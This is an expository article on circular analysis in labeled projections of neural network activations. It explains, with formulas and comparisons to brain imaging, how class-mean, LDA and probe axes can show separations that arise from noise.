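# Circular analysis in labeled projections of neural network activations

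## What is a labeled projection, and what is it offered to show?

A labeled projection plots a neural network's internal states in one, two or three dimensions, on axes chosen using the labels that color the points. Such plots are common in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what networks compute internally. A typical one shows a few hundred dots in two distinct clouds, blue for honest answers and red for dishonest ones, and researchers offer the gap between the clouds as evidence that the network represents honesty. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) propose separation of this general kind as a diagnostic of how robustly a model represents a concept. Whether a plot supports that reading depends a good deal on how its axes were chosen.

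### Activations, labels, n and d

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then revises those lists, mixing in information from other tokens. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position for one input. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes this stream as a shared channel that the parts of each layer read from and write to. Plots of a language model's activations usually take them from this stream.

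A concept label is a tag that a researcher attaches to an input, such as "honest" or "dishonest", or "secure code" or "insecure code". The researcher keeps the label in their own records and does not give it to the network.

Below, n is the number of labeled examples and d is the number of entries in each activation. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model with 32 layers and d = 4,096, and fits each direction on 250 prompts with two alternative endings each, so n = 500. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but these proportions are still common. The model's designers set d, usually in the thousands, while n often stays in the hundreds because someone has to write, generate or check every labeled prompt.

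The dimension d can overstate how much room the points have, because the activations may vary mostly along a few directions. The effective dimension accounts for this. It is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along d perpendicular directions. It equals d when the variance is the same in all directions, and ten when the variance is the same in ten directions and zero in the rest. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports this quantity as the participation ratio.

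### From prompts to colored points

One of the 36 behaviors in Braun's thesis is "myopic reward", a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. One prompt offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars today. Braun makes two copies of the prompt, one with A filled in as the answer and one with B, runs both through the network, and saves the layer 13 activation at the answer letter. Doing this for 250 prompts gives 500 points in a 4,096-dimensional space, half of them labeled myopic.

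To draw them one needs an axis. An axis is a list of d weights, w, and a point's coordinate on it is the weighted sum of the point's own d entries, w·a. Braun's main choice is the class-mean direction, s = μ₊ − μ₋, the average myopic activation minus the average non-myopic one. With μ for the midpoint between the two averages, the coordinate of an activation a is

κ = 2 (a − μ)·s / ‖s‖².

The last step is to mark each κ on a line and color it by its label. The only change needed for a two-dimensional scatterplot is a second list of weights.

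On this scale, the formula puts the two class averages at exactly +1 and −1 whatever the labels mean, so the distance between them is uninformative. How distinct the classes are depends on how widely the points scatter around those averages. Braun therefore divides the distance between the projected averages by the within-class standard deviation (the square root of the mean of the two class variances). "Separation" below refers to that ratio. A second measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other; 0.5 is chance and 1 means no overlap between the classes.

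Braun computes both measures on the activations used to fit the axis, so the result is an in-sample separation, although the thesis does test the effect of steering on separate prompts. Held-out separation is the same ratio computed on examples that were not used to fit or choose the projection.

### How the labels get into the axes

The standard method that ignores labels is principal component analysis, or PCA, which picks perpendicular axes in order of how much the data vary along them. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) could find no earlier PCA scatterplot than one from 1960, which shows shell measurements of 48 turtles. Females of that species are larger, so sex differences can appear in the plot even though no axis was fitted to sex. *CLUE* (2025) includes a PCA plot of changes in a language model's activations, colored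 by whether the model's attempt succeeded. The colors overlap in shallow layers and form compact clusters in the final ones.

Labels can help reveal a concept that PCA misses. PCA displays the directions in which the data vary most, and a real concept may not be among them. When de Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, each encoded by a language model as 768 numbers, the first two components accounted for 6.6% of the variance. A distinction that lies in the other 93% can be invisible in a plot of those two components. Methods that use labels are designed to find such distinctions, and they do so in different ways.

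The class-mean direction is the difference between the average activations of two groups, and labels are used only to sort activations into those groups. It takes little compute and is popular. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) takes the mean difference between activations from secure and insecure code and defines it as the model's concept of code security. By that definition, almost any two labeled groups define a concept, because the averages of two finite sets of measured vectors are almost never identical.

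Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. For two classes, the axis is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the pooled within-class covariance. The inverse turns the axis away from directions in which each class is widely spread. If each class is spread equally in all directions, the LDA axis and the class-mean direction coincide. K classes yield at most K − 1 axes. Σ has no inverse when the number of activations n is smaller than the dimension d. For example, 500 activations in two classes give a Σ of rank at most 498 in 4,096 dimensions. The analyst then has to reduce the data to fewer dimensions first, add a constant to the diagonal of Σ, or use a pseudo-inverse, and each choice yields a somewhat different projection.

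A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict the label from the activation. Its weights are then used as the axis. Braun's version is a logistic regression with the labels coded 1 and 0. Because training fits the weights to all the points, not just the two class averages, a probe can separate classes that overlap heavily along the class-mean direction.

Partial least squares, widely used in chemistry, finds the direction along which the projected data covary most with the label, removes what that direction accounts for, and repeats. With two classes and centered data, its first axis is exactly the class-mean direction, which is easy to miss because different fields use different names for the two.

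One can also average each class into a single point, run PCA on the averages, and project the individual activations onto the resulting axes, which are the principal components of the class means. If the caption says only "PCA", readers can't tell that labels shaped the axes. With three classes, the plotted plane passes through all three averages. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) includes a borderline case in its appendix. It injects a concept into the network at one of ten positions, averages the resulting activations over 30 repetitions for each pairing of concept and position, runs PCA on the averages, and colors the points by position. Each point averages the activations for one concept at one position, not for the whole position, but the position labels still helped determine which activations were averaged together.

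Other methods search more openly, such as projection pursuit, in which the analyst looks through many low-dimensional views for one that shows differences between labeled groups. In *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations*, Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2015) examine the results of such a search when there are few observations relative to the number of variables.

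The remaining methods, t-SNE and UMAP, don't use weighted sums. They arrange points on the page so that near neighbors in the original space stay near neighbors, and in their usual form they ignore labels. UMAP also has a supervised mode, which takes the labels as an extra input. *UMAP for Supervised Dimension Reduction and Metric Learning*, a guide to the umap-learn software, applies both modes to 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The coats, shirts and pullovers overlap badly without labels, but all ten classes separate cleanly when labels are included. The guide describes this separation as expected because "we gave the algorithm all the class information".

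### Why a plot can be circular without reporting a number

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose an analysis and to report its result, without correcting for the choice. One correction is selective inference, a family of tests that remain valid even when the same data suggested the hypothesis. The best-known account of the error comes from brain imaging. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes researchers who picked out the brain locations that responded to a condition and then used the same recordings to measure how strongly those locations responded.

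Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat selecting locations and fitting an axis as the same operation, because both assign weights. Selecting a location gives it a weight of one and every other location a weight of zero, while fitting an axis gives each of the d entries a weight of any size. Their criterion is whether the result would be independent of the choice of weights if there were no real effect. PCA axes computed without the labels meet this criterion, at least if nobody chose the plot for how its colored points were arranged. A class-mean direction fails it because, even if the labels were meaningless, the two groups would differ a little by chance in each of thousands of entries. The weights would line up with those differences, and the plot would display them, possibly as two clearly separated clouds.

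Kriegeskorte and colleagues argue that circular analysis can distort a scatterplot even without a statistical test. A circular choice distorts the description of the data first, and a test fails only because it rests on that description. A reader who draws a conclusion from the plot by eye goes wrong for the same reason. A common objection is that a scatterplot tests nothing, and some definitions seem to support this objection. For example, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a 2019 guide for authors and reviewers, describes circular analysis by the distortion it causes in a statistical test.

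Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, treat the plot as the test statistic and the human viewer as the test. In this framework, a viewer who sees two clouds and concludes that the network distinguishes the classes is rejecting the hypothesis that labels and activations are unrelated. But the viewer has no threshold for rejecting it. Most people learn what chance looks like from ordinary scatterplots, in which randomly assigned colors mix, and that experience is a poor guide to a plot whose axes were fitted to keep the colors apart.

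Authors can fairly defend the figure as an illustration of a result they establish elsewhere if that other evidence exists and the caption makes the figure's role clear. Kriegeskorte and colleagues would accept even a hand-made drawing as pure illustration. They object to a figure that mixes illustration with data, so that it passes for data even though the hypothesis helped to arrange it.

The network may still represent the concept even when the analysis is circular. Circular analysis is a problem because it can produce similar plots from a real difference and from noise.

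### Four claims

Authors print these figures in support of quite different statements. In rising order of strength:

1. These points separate along this axis.
2. New examples would separate along it too.
3. The separation reflects something the network learned, beyond what its inputs already carry.
4. The network uses it.

The first claim is that the n recorded vectors separate by label along one direction, and the figure is enough to establish it. The claim is nearly useless when researchers used the labels to choose that direction.

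Testing the second claim requires held-out examples. The umap-learn guide demonstrates this with the clothing pictures by fitting the supervised layout on the training images and then placing the test images without their labels. Most land with their class, but some T-shirts end up among the shirts and some pullovers among the coats, so the perfectly clean plot made the method look better than it is. The printed code for a later example, on galaxy images, makes the test array another name for the training array, so the plot meant to check new galaxies shows the fitted ones again.

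Deciding which prompts count as new takes some care. If the same question appears once with an honest answer and once with a dishonest one, a random split can put one version in the fitting set and the other in the test set. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* includes a control that keeps all versions of a question on the same side. It also shuffles the labels ten times for a baseline. The full form of the shuffling control is a shuffled-label refit, which permutes the labels and repeats the whole analysis, including every fit and every choice.

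The third claim can fail even when the second holds. In Braun's example, the two copies of a prompt differ in a single letter, and Braun records the activation at that letter. If the dataset always made B the myopic answer, new examples would separate cleanly, but the plot would show only the difference between an A and a B, which would also appear in the activations of a network with random weights. Differences in length and style can also separate the examples, and they are harder to notice. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* therefore compares honest and dishonest responses matched for length, in 20 bins, and checks how varied their vocabulary is.

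The fourth claim is about cause, and a plot alone cannot establish it. These figures come closest to supporting it through steering, in which a researcher adds the class-mean direction back into the activations to push the model's behavior one way. Braun finds that behaviors whose activations separate better along that direction are easier to steer, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across several model families. That paper's results are correlations, and it leaves open whether the model uses these separations during steering or whether they are "merely geometric properties of the representation space".

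## Why can a projection separate labels that mean nothing, and by how much?

If three points in a plane, not all on one line, are each colored blue or red by a coin toss, there are eight possible colorings, and some straight line separates the blue points from the red in each. Four points can't always be separated this way. If they sit at the corners of a square, a line can separate the colors in 14 of the 16 colorings, but not in the two where opposite corners match. Separating three points by color is therefore no evidence that the colors mean anything, but it would be remarkable to find a line that separated forty randomly placed points.

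Activations have far more dimensions than points on a page. In d dimensions, the counterpart of the line is a hyperplane, the set of points where w·a + b = 0, for d weights w and a threshold b. Requiring w·a + b to equal +1 for every blue activation and −1 for every red one gives n equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points have no exact linear coincidences, the equations have a solution for any coloring. With d = 4,096, some axis perfectly separates any labeling of up to 4,097 such activations. *RAPTOR* (2026), which introduces a method for training linear probes, reports that labeled activations are often nearly linearly separable. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, they would be just as separable with random labels.

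### Cover's count

Beyond d + 1 points, some labelings start to fail. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many survive, and published the result in a journal the following year. The count assumes that the points are in general position, which for a hyperplane with a threshold means that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane (in the plane, no three on a line). The number of labelings that a hyperplane can separate is then

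C(n, d) = 2 Σ (n−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, …, d.

For four points in the plane, this gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which matches the count for the square. Cover states the theorem for hyperplanes through the origin, where the sum stops at d − 1. A threshold acts as one more weight, so the sum here runs to d.

The proof adds one point at a time. If some hyperplane separates the existing points by label, a new point can take at least one of the two labels and leave the set separable. It can take either label exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through it, because shifting that hyperplane slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so the number of labelings that allow either label is the count for n points in d − 1 dimensions. Therefore C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and applying this recurrence repeatedly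 gives the formula.

Dividing the count by 2ⁿ, the number of all labelings, gives the fraction that are separable. This fraction equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads, which is exactly one half when n = 2(d + 1). For d = 4,096, a hyperplane can therefore perfectly separate half of all possible labelings of 8,194 points. The fraction falls sharply around this value, from about 98.5% at 8,000 points to about 1.2% at 8,400.

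Real activations may not be in general position. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the same expression as an upper limit for any set of points, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the number of separable labelings falls when points are not in general position, although the exact number is then harder to find. For example, if two inputs with different labels produce identical activations, no axis can separate them. But only an exact coincidence breaks general position. Points scattered very close to a flat sheet still satisfy the condition, so a direction with almost no variance adds as much to Cover's count as the direction with the most.

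Cover also asked what a separating hyperplane implies about a new point. A new point is ambiguous if some hyperplanes that separate the old points put it with the blue ones and others put it with the red. When n is at most d, every new point is ambiguous under every labeling, so perfect separation of 500 activations in 4,096 dimensions does not, alone, constrain how the 501st is classified. Even with three examples per dimension, Cover's formula gives about half of new points as ambiguous for a typical separable labeling. Real classes tend to bunch together, and training algorithms tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap. Both help in practice, but Cover left them out.

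### Data piling

The equations above put every blue point at exactly +1 and every red point at exactly −1, so each cloud shrinks to a single dot. Statisticians call this data piling. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, showed that infinitely many axes have this property within the space that the data span, and studied the one that puts the two piles farthest apart. Complete piling becomes possible once d ≥ n − 1, according to *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017), which is the same threshold as before, n ≤ d + 1. The support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest gap between classes, produces partial piling because the points on each edge of the gap land on the same coordinate.

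On a piling axis the within-class standard deviation is zero, so the in-sample separation is infinite for any labels. A simple Gaussian model shows how little this separation has to do with the points themselves. In the model, activations are independent draws from the same distribution, each of their d entries is normal with mean zero and variance one, and the labels are assigned at random, with n/2 in each class. Along any axis fixed in advance, the points have a standard deviation of one and both classes have the same distribution. Along the maximal piling axis, the two piles are about 2√((d − n + 2)/n) apart, which is 8.8 for d = 4,096 and n = 200. New draws projected onto that axis have a standard deviation of one and center on the middle of the gap, where there were no fitted points, with the two classes mixed together. Near the limit of n = d + 1 the two piles nearly touch, but plotting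 software stretches the axis to fill the frame, so a reader would not notice how small the gap is.

The maximal piling direction has a bad reputation as a classifier. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) attributes its poor performance on new data to excessive dependence on the training data.

### The class-mean direction in pure noise

The class-mean direction is safer because it is computed without searching for a gap, but it still produces a large gap in the same Gaussian model.

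Each class average is a mean of n/2 draws, so each of its entries has variance 2/n. The difference s between the two averages has variance 4/n in each entry, and its squared length, a sum over d entries, is about 4d/n. Now project the points onto s. The distance between the projected averages is the length of s itself, or 2√(d/n). The spread of each class around its average is still one, because in Gaussian data the class averages are independent of the deviations from them, and s depends only on the averages. The false separation is therefore

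2√(d/n) within-class standard deviations.

For d = 4,096 and n = 200 this comes to 9.05. On new points it is zero, apart from sampling error.

Chance differences of only about 0.14 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 entries combine to produce a gap of about 9 standard deviations (√4,096 × 0.14). Two normal distributions that far apart have no visible overlap. Biologists and neuroimagers have deliberately produced plots like this from noise, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on anything specific to their fields.

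The false separation is larger when the classes are unequal in size. In general, it is √(d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)), where n₊ and n₋ are the class sizes. With 20 examples in one class and 180 in the other, it rises from 9 to about 15 because the average of only 20 points is noisy. With three equal classes and a plane drawn through their averages, each pair of clouds is √(6d/n) apart, or about 11 for the same d and n. The figure then shows three tight clusters at the corners of a roughly equilateral triangle. A reader could easily mistake this regular arrangement for a discovery about how the network organizes the three concepts.

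### Adding a real difference

Suppose now that the classes really do differ, with true averages D standard deviations apart. The measured direction s is the true difference plus the same noise as before, so its squared length is about D² + 4d/n. The in-sample separation is the length of s:

in-sample ≈ √(D² + 4d/n).

A new point knows nothing of the noise in s. Only the part of s that lies along the true difference separates new points, which gives

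held-out ≈ D² / √(D² + 4d/n).

With D = 1, d = 4,096 and n = 200, the in-sample separation is 9.1 and the held-out separation is 0.11. With n = 20,000, they are 1.35 and 0.74. The table gives more cases for d = 4,096. Each cell shows the in-sample separation, then the held-out separation.

| True separation D | n = 200 | n = 2,000 | n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.05 / 0 | 2.86 / 0 | 0.91 / 0 |
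| 1 | 9.11 / 0.11 | 3.03 / 0.33 | 1.35 / 0.74 |
| 3 | 9.54 / 0.94 | 4.15 / 2.17 | 3.13 / 2.87 |

In the first column, going from no difference to D = 1 raises the in-sample separation by only 0.06. The error in estimating the within-class spread from 200 points is enough to shift the separation by about 0.45 from one sample to the next, so the plot cannot distinguish the two cases. Even D = 3, a strong difference with an AUC of 0.98 along the correct axis, adds only half a standard deviation to the gap that noise produces by itself.

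The two formulas multiply to D², so the true separation is the geometric mean of the in-sample and held-out separations. The in-sample value overstates the true separation, and the held-out value understates it because the fitted axis points partly in the wrong direction. A low held-out separation at n = 200 is therefore compatible with a real and fairly large difference whose direction the sample was too small to estimate accurately.

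Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, reached the held-out formula while studying why classifiers for tumor samples failed when they used thousands of gene measurements. Their first theorem bounds the error rate of a rule that classifies a new point by its position along the class-mean direction, with each entry rescaled by its variance. With equal classes and uncorrelated entries of equal variance, the bound reduces to the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds half of D²/√(D² + 4d/n). For D = 1 and n = 200, this gives an error rate of 48%, compared with 31% for the best possible axis. Fan and Fan call the mechanism noise accumulation. An analyst can estimate each entry of the averages accurately and still get a useless direction, because the errors add up over thousands of entries. They show that the rule can do no better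 than random guessing even when the two classes are perfectly distinguishable.

### Uneven variance and the effective dimension

All of this assumes equal variance in every direction. Activations are nothing like that, and for the class-mean direction the departure helps.

Let the within-class covariance have eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, and keep the labels random. The noise in s now follows the same uneven pattern as the data, so the squared length of s is about (4/n) Σλ. But s also leans toward the high-variance directions, where each class is widely spread, and the variance of the points along s is about Σλ² / Σλ. Dividing the squared length by this variance gives a squared separation of

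(4/n) × (Σλ)² / Σλ².

The last factor is the effective dimension. The false separation of the class-mean direction is therefore about 2√(d_eff/n), the earlier formula with d_eff in place of d. If the activations have an effective dimension of 50, then 200 examples give a false separation of about 1 instead of 9, and an AUC of 0.76. That is a visible shift between two heavily overlapping clouds, and a researcher could still mistake it for a weak effect, but nobody would describe it as two clusters. (The formulas for a real difference do not carry over so neatly, since they then depend on whether the difference lies along high-variance directions or low-variance ones.)

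How well a projection can separate meaningless labels therefore depends a good deal on the effective dimension of real activations. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, recorded activations from six small and medium-sized language models on Wikipedia text and computed the effective dimension at the final layer. The last two columns below show the formula's results for those values.

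| Model | Width d | Effective dimension | False separation, n = 200 | False separation, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 31 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

The effective dimension does not track the width. Pythia-70m is the narrowest of the six models and has by far the highest value, while at a middle layer the Qwen models fall to between 1.02 and 1.09, so a single direction carries nearly all the variance. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several 12-layer models of width 768 and measured an effective dimension of about ten in the middle of the network and seventy or more at the end. The effective dimension also depends on the prompts. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral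 Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared eighteen models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on prompts that call for a one-word answer. The leading directions in which those prompts differed had a single-digit effective rank that hardly changed with model width. Concept datasets, with hundreds of prompts built on one template, are probably more like Guda's prompts than like Wikipedia.

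Small samples bias these measurements downward. *Intention Collapse* (2026) notes that a covariance matrix estimated from N examples has rank at most N − 1, which caps any effective dimension computed from it. The reciprocal of the estimate is roughly 1/d_eff + 1/N. From 200 prompts, data with a true effective dimension of 4,096 would appear to have 191, while data with a true value of 20 would appear to have 18. An estimate is therefore trustworthy only when it is far below the number of examples. Quemy's 20,000 text positions are enough to keep this bias small. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds 57 to 59 active directions out of 4,096 in a Llama model, but it uses only 200 prompts and a different measure, the number of singular values above a fixed cutoff. With that many prompts, at least 3,897 directions must show no variance, even if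 the network uses them.

On this evidence, if a raw class-mean plot of a few hundred activations shows two cleanly separated clouds, the separation is unlikely to be pure noise. Braun's thesis, which uses 500 positive and 500 negative activations in 4,096 dimensions, provides a check. If variance were equal in every dimension, all 36 behaviors would show a false separation of about 4, with almost no overlap between classes. But Braun finds considerable overlap along the class-mean direction for the behaviors that are hardest to steer. Part of the reason is probably uneven variance, and part is the pairing of prompts. Each prompt appears once in each class, so whatever the two copies share cancels in the difference of averages but adds to the spread within each class. If the copies share half of the variance, the false separation falls by about 30%.

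A second result in the thesis shows how noisy the direction is. Braun computed the class-mean direction from random subsets of the prompt pairs and compared it with the direction from all 500. For most behaviors the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. In pure noise it would average at most √(100/500), or 0.45, with 100 pairs and √(150/500), or 0.55, with 150. A similarity of 0.9 with 100 pairs implies that noise makes up about a ninth of the squared length of the direction at Braun's usual sample of 250 pairs. So in most of these datasets the two groups of activations do differ, and the plots mainly show that difference, but this result doesn't establish that the groups differ in the named behavior.

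Routine preprocessing can remove this protection. Many analysts standardize activations by dividing each entry by its standard deviation. *RAPTOR* does so to keep a few high-variance entries from dominating the fit, which is a sound reason when fitting a probe. But if one entry has 90% of the variance and 4,095 uncorrelated entries share the rest equally, the effective dimension is 1.2 and the false class-mean separation for n = 200 is about 0.16. Standardizing gives every entry the same variance, which raises the effective dimension to 4,096 and the false separation to 9. Deleting the top few principal components has a similar effect.

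An analyst looking for a concept that the network uses may well need to look in low-variance directions. Quemy found that the two directions carrying 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small contribute almost nothing to its predictions of the next word, which depend on roughly 400 low-variance directions. However, noise has a much larger effect in those low-variance directions.

### Why LDA and unregularized probes lose the protection

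LDA makes this adjustment automatically. Stretching one direction of the data tenfold would shrink the LDA weight on that direction tenfold and leave the plot unchanged. A chance difference between the classes therefore counts as much in a direction of tiny variance as in the widest one. The false separation depends only on d and n, and a low effective dimension does not reduce it.

In the Gaussian model with random labels and two equal classes, the expected squared in-sample separation along the LDA axis is

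(4d/n) × (n − 2)/(n − d − 3).

This is, up to a constant, the expected value of the statistic in Hotelling's test for a difference between two averages. The first factor is the squared class-mean separation for equal variances. The second arises because LDA estimates Σ from the same points and favors directions in which that estimate is too small. For d = 100 and n = 200, the factors are 2.0 and 2.04, and their product is about 4.1. Meaningless labels with two examples per dimension therefore give a separation of about 2 and an AUC of about 0.92. If the effective dimension of the same data were 20, the class-mean direction would show a false separation of only 0.6. At d = 190, the LDA separation is above 10.

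*Geometric Dimensionality Reduction for Subsequent Classification* (Vogelstein, Bridgeford and colleagues, 2017) compares running LDA when Σ has no inverse to fitting a line to a single point, because both have infinitely many equally good answers. Chang et al. describe the maximal data piling direction as the natural extension of LDA to this case, since it has the largest gap between the classes among all axes with no within-class scatter.

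The output of an LDA program then depends on how it handles the missing inverse, which captions rarely mention. Using the pseudo-inverse of the total covariance gives the maximal piling direction, with infinite in-sample separation. Using the pseudo-inverse of the within-class covariance discards the directions in which piling occurs, so the false separation is only about 0.45 in the equal-variance model with d = 4,096 and n = 200. Two figures labeled "LDA" and made from the same activations can therefore look very different.

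Braun also found that the two classes did not overlap along the LDA axis, even for a behavior whose classes overlapped heavily along the class-mean direction. Braun takes this to show that LDA can find a better direction for separating the classes because it considers the covariance. That may be right, but with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, an axis with no overlap exists for every labeling, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence unless one knows how the software handled Σ. Across the 36 behaviors, LDA separation did not correlate significantly with class-mean separation. One would expect this if the LDA figures partly measured how well each dataset's noise could be fitted, but Braun's explanation, complex geometry, would also produce it.

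A logistic probe without a penalty has the same weakness for a different reason. When a hyperplane separates the training points, doubling all its weights always lowers the training loss, because the predicted probabilities move closer to 0 and 1. As *RAPTOR* explains, the weights grow without limit while the training loss approaches zero, and the solution becomes numerically unstable. Training ends when the software's stopping rule is met, and the resulting axis separates the training points even if their labels mean nothing.

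### Ridge penalties and prior PCA

A ridge penalty adds a constant to every eigenvalue of Σ before inversion or, in a logistic probe, penalizes large weights. The LDA axis approaches the class-mean direction as the constant grows and, when n < d, the maximal piling direction as the constant shrinks toward zero. At intermediate values, the method rescales directions whose variance is well above the constant and leaves the others nearly unchanged.

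Ridge therefore makes the false separation finite, but cannot reduce it below that of the class-mean direction. If the effective dimension is 20 and n is 200, a strong penalty can reduce it to about 0.6. If the analyst has raised the effective dimension into the thousands by standardizing the activations, no amount of ridge will help the picture. *RAPTOR* chooses the strength of the penalty by how well the probe predicts a validation set, separately for each model, layer and concept. This is a sensible way to find an axis that works on new examples, but the training points still don't fairly show how well that axis separates the labels, because a probe with finite weights can separate all of them perfectly.

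*Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* shows that the best ridge penalty can be negative. When the classes truly differ and a few directions dominate the variance, a discriminant with a negative penalty, projected onto a suitable subspace, can make new points pile up too, and in the limit of very high dimension it classifies them perfectly. Extreme separation of the fitted points is therefore not in itself a sign of error, but it looks the same whether or not it will recur on new points.

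If the analyst first uses PCA to reduce the activations to k components, without using the labels, and then runs LDA, the false separation follows the LDA formula with k in place of d. For n = 200, the false separation is about 0.46 with ten components, 1.2 with fifty, and 2.0 with a hundred. To interpret such a figure, a reader therefore mainly needs to know k and n. The reader also needs to know how the analyst chose k, because trying several values and keeping the one with the clearest clusters lets the labels influence the choice.

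PCA may discard the concept along with the noise. Vogelstein and colleagues simulated 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions and tested several projections on 10,000 new examples. When the class difference lay along the direction of greatest variance, PCA did about as well as the best possible classifier. When the difference lay mostly in low-variance directions, PCA did worse, and a version of LDA restricted to the leading within-class components did no better than chance. Their method, which did well in every setting, takes the class-mean direction as its first axis and uses the leading within-class components for the rest. By the arithmetic above, that first axis would show a false separation on the 100 fitted examples. When Vogelstein and colleagues illustrate the method on handwritten digits, they plot examples that were not used for fitting.

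Quemy's measurements suggest that discarding low-variance components harms language models' predictions too. Keeping only the top 32 principal components of GPT-2 small's final layer, which hold about 99% of the variance, raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 29 to 269.

### When fitting on the displayed labels is harmless

The formulas also identify the cases in which a figure drawn on its own training points is close to what new points would show. For the class-mean direction with equal variances, the in-sample separation overstates the true one by less than 5% when 4d/n is below about a tenth of D², or

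n > 40 d / D².

For D = 1 and d = 4,096, this requires about 164,000 examples, and for D = 5 about 6,600. When the variance is uneven, replacing d with the effective dimension gives a rough estimate. For an effective dimension of 20, the estimate is 800 examples for D = 1 and 200 for D = 2, and many published datasets are that large.

LDA and unpenalized probes need more, and for them the full dimension counts. Adding a true difference to the LDA formula gives an expected squared separation of (D² + 4d/n)(n − 2)/(n − d − 3), and keeping the overstatement below 5% takes roughly

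n > 10 d (1 + 4/D²).

The requirement is 50 examples per dimension for D = 1 and about 14 for D = 3. It never drops below ten per dimension, however large D is, because estimating Σ takes that many. For raw activations with d = 4,096, D = 1 requires over 200,000 examples. Reducing the activations to 20 components with PCA first lowers this to 1,000.

In all these conditions, n is the number of independent examples. An analyst who records activations at 50 token positions in each of 40 prompts plots 2,000 points. But if labels are assigned per prompt and positions within a prompt resemble one another, each class average is about as noisy as an average of 20 prompts. The correct n is then closer to 40 than to 2,000, and the false separation can be up to seven times what the analyst would calculate with n = 2,000.

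## What did other sciences learn from the same mistake?

Brain imagers, biologists who measure skulls and jaws, and chemists who analyze body fluids have all published figures whose patterns came partly from the fitting procedure. In each field, someone eventually ran the standard analysis on random numbers and found similar patterns.

### Brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Researchers can't discuss every voxel, so they usually pick a few to analyze in detail. Kriegeskorte and colleagues ran two demonstrations of what happens when researchers use the same recordings to pick the voxels and to analyze them.

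The first example used a real experiment in which volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers examined the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps recognize objects, and kept the voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the object category and the task with over 90% accuracy.

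The analysis gave equivalent accuracies when the recordings were replaced with random numbers. The test runs had helped to choose the voxels, even though the split between training and test runs looked proper, so the chosen voxels were those whose noise happened to agree across the two halves. With voxels chosen independently of the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The circular analysis had given the two effects similar scores, though only one survived correction. An interpretability researcher makes the same error by choosing the best layer on all the prompts and then holding out half of them for the plot.

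The second demonstration used a simulated brain of 18,000 voxels. A block of 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. Kriegeskorte and colleagues located the block by comparing A with D, with a strict correction for the number of voxels tested, and then averaged the same data over the region they had found. The region really was active, but some voxels at its edge had passed the threshold only because noise raised their response to A, so the region often seemed to respond more to A than to B. In 100 repetitions, a test of A against B was significant at the 5% level 20 times and at the 1% level 9 times.

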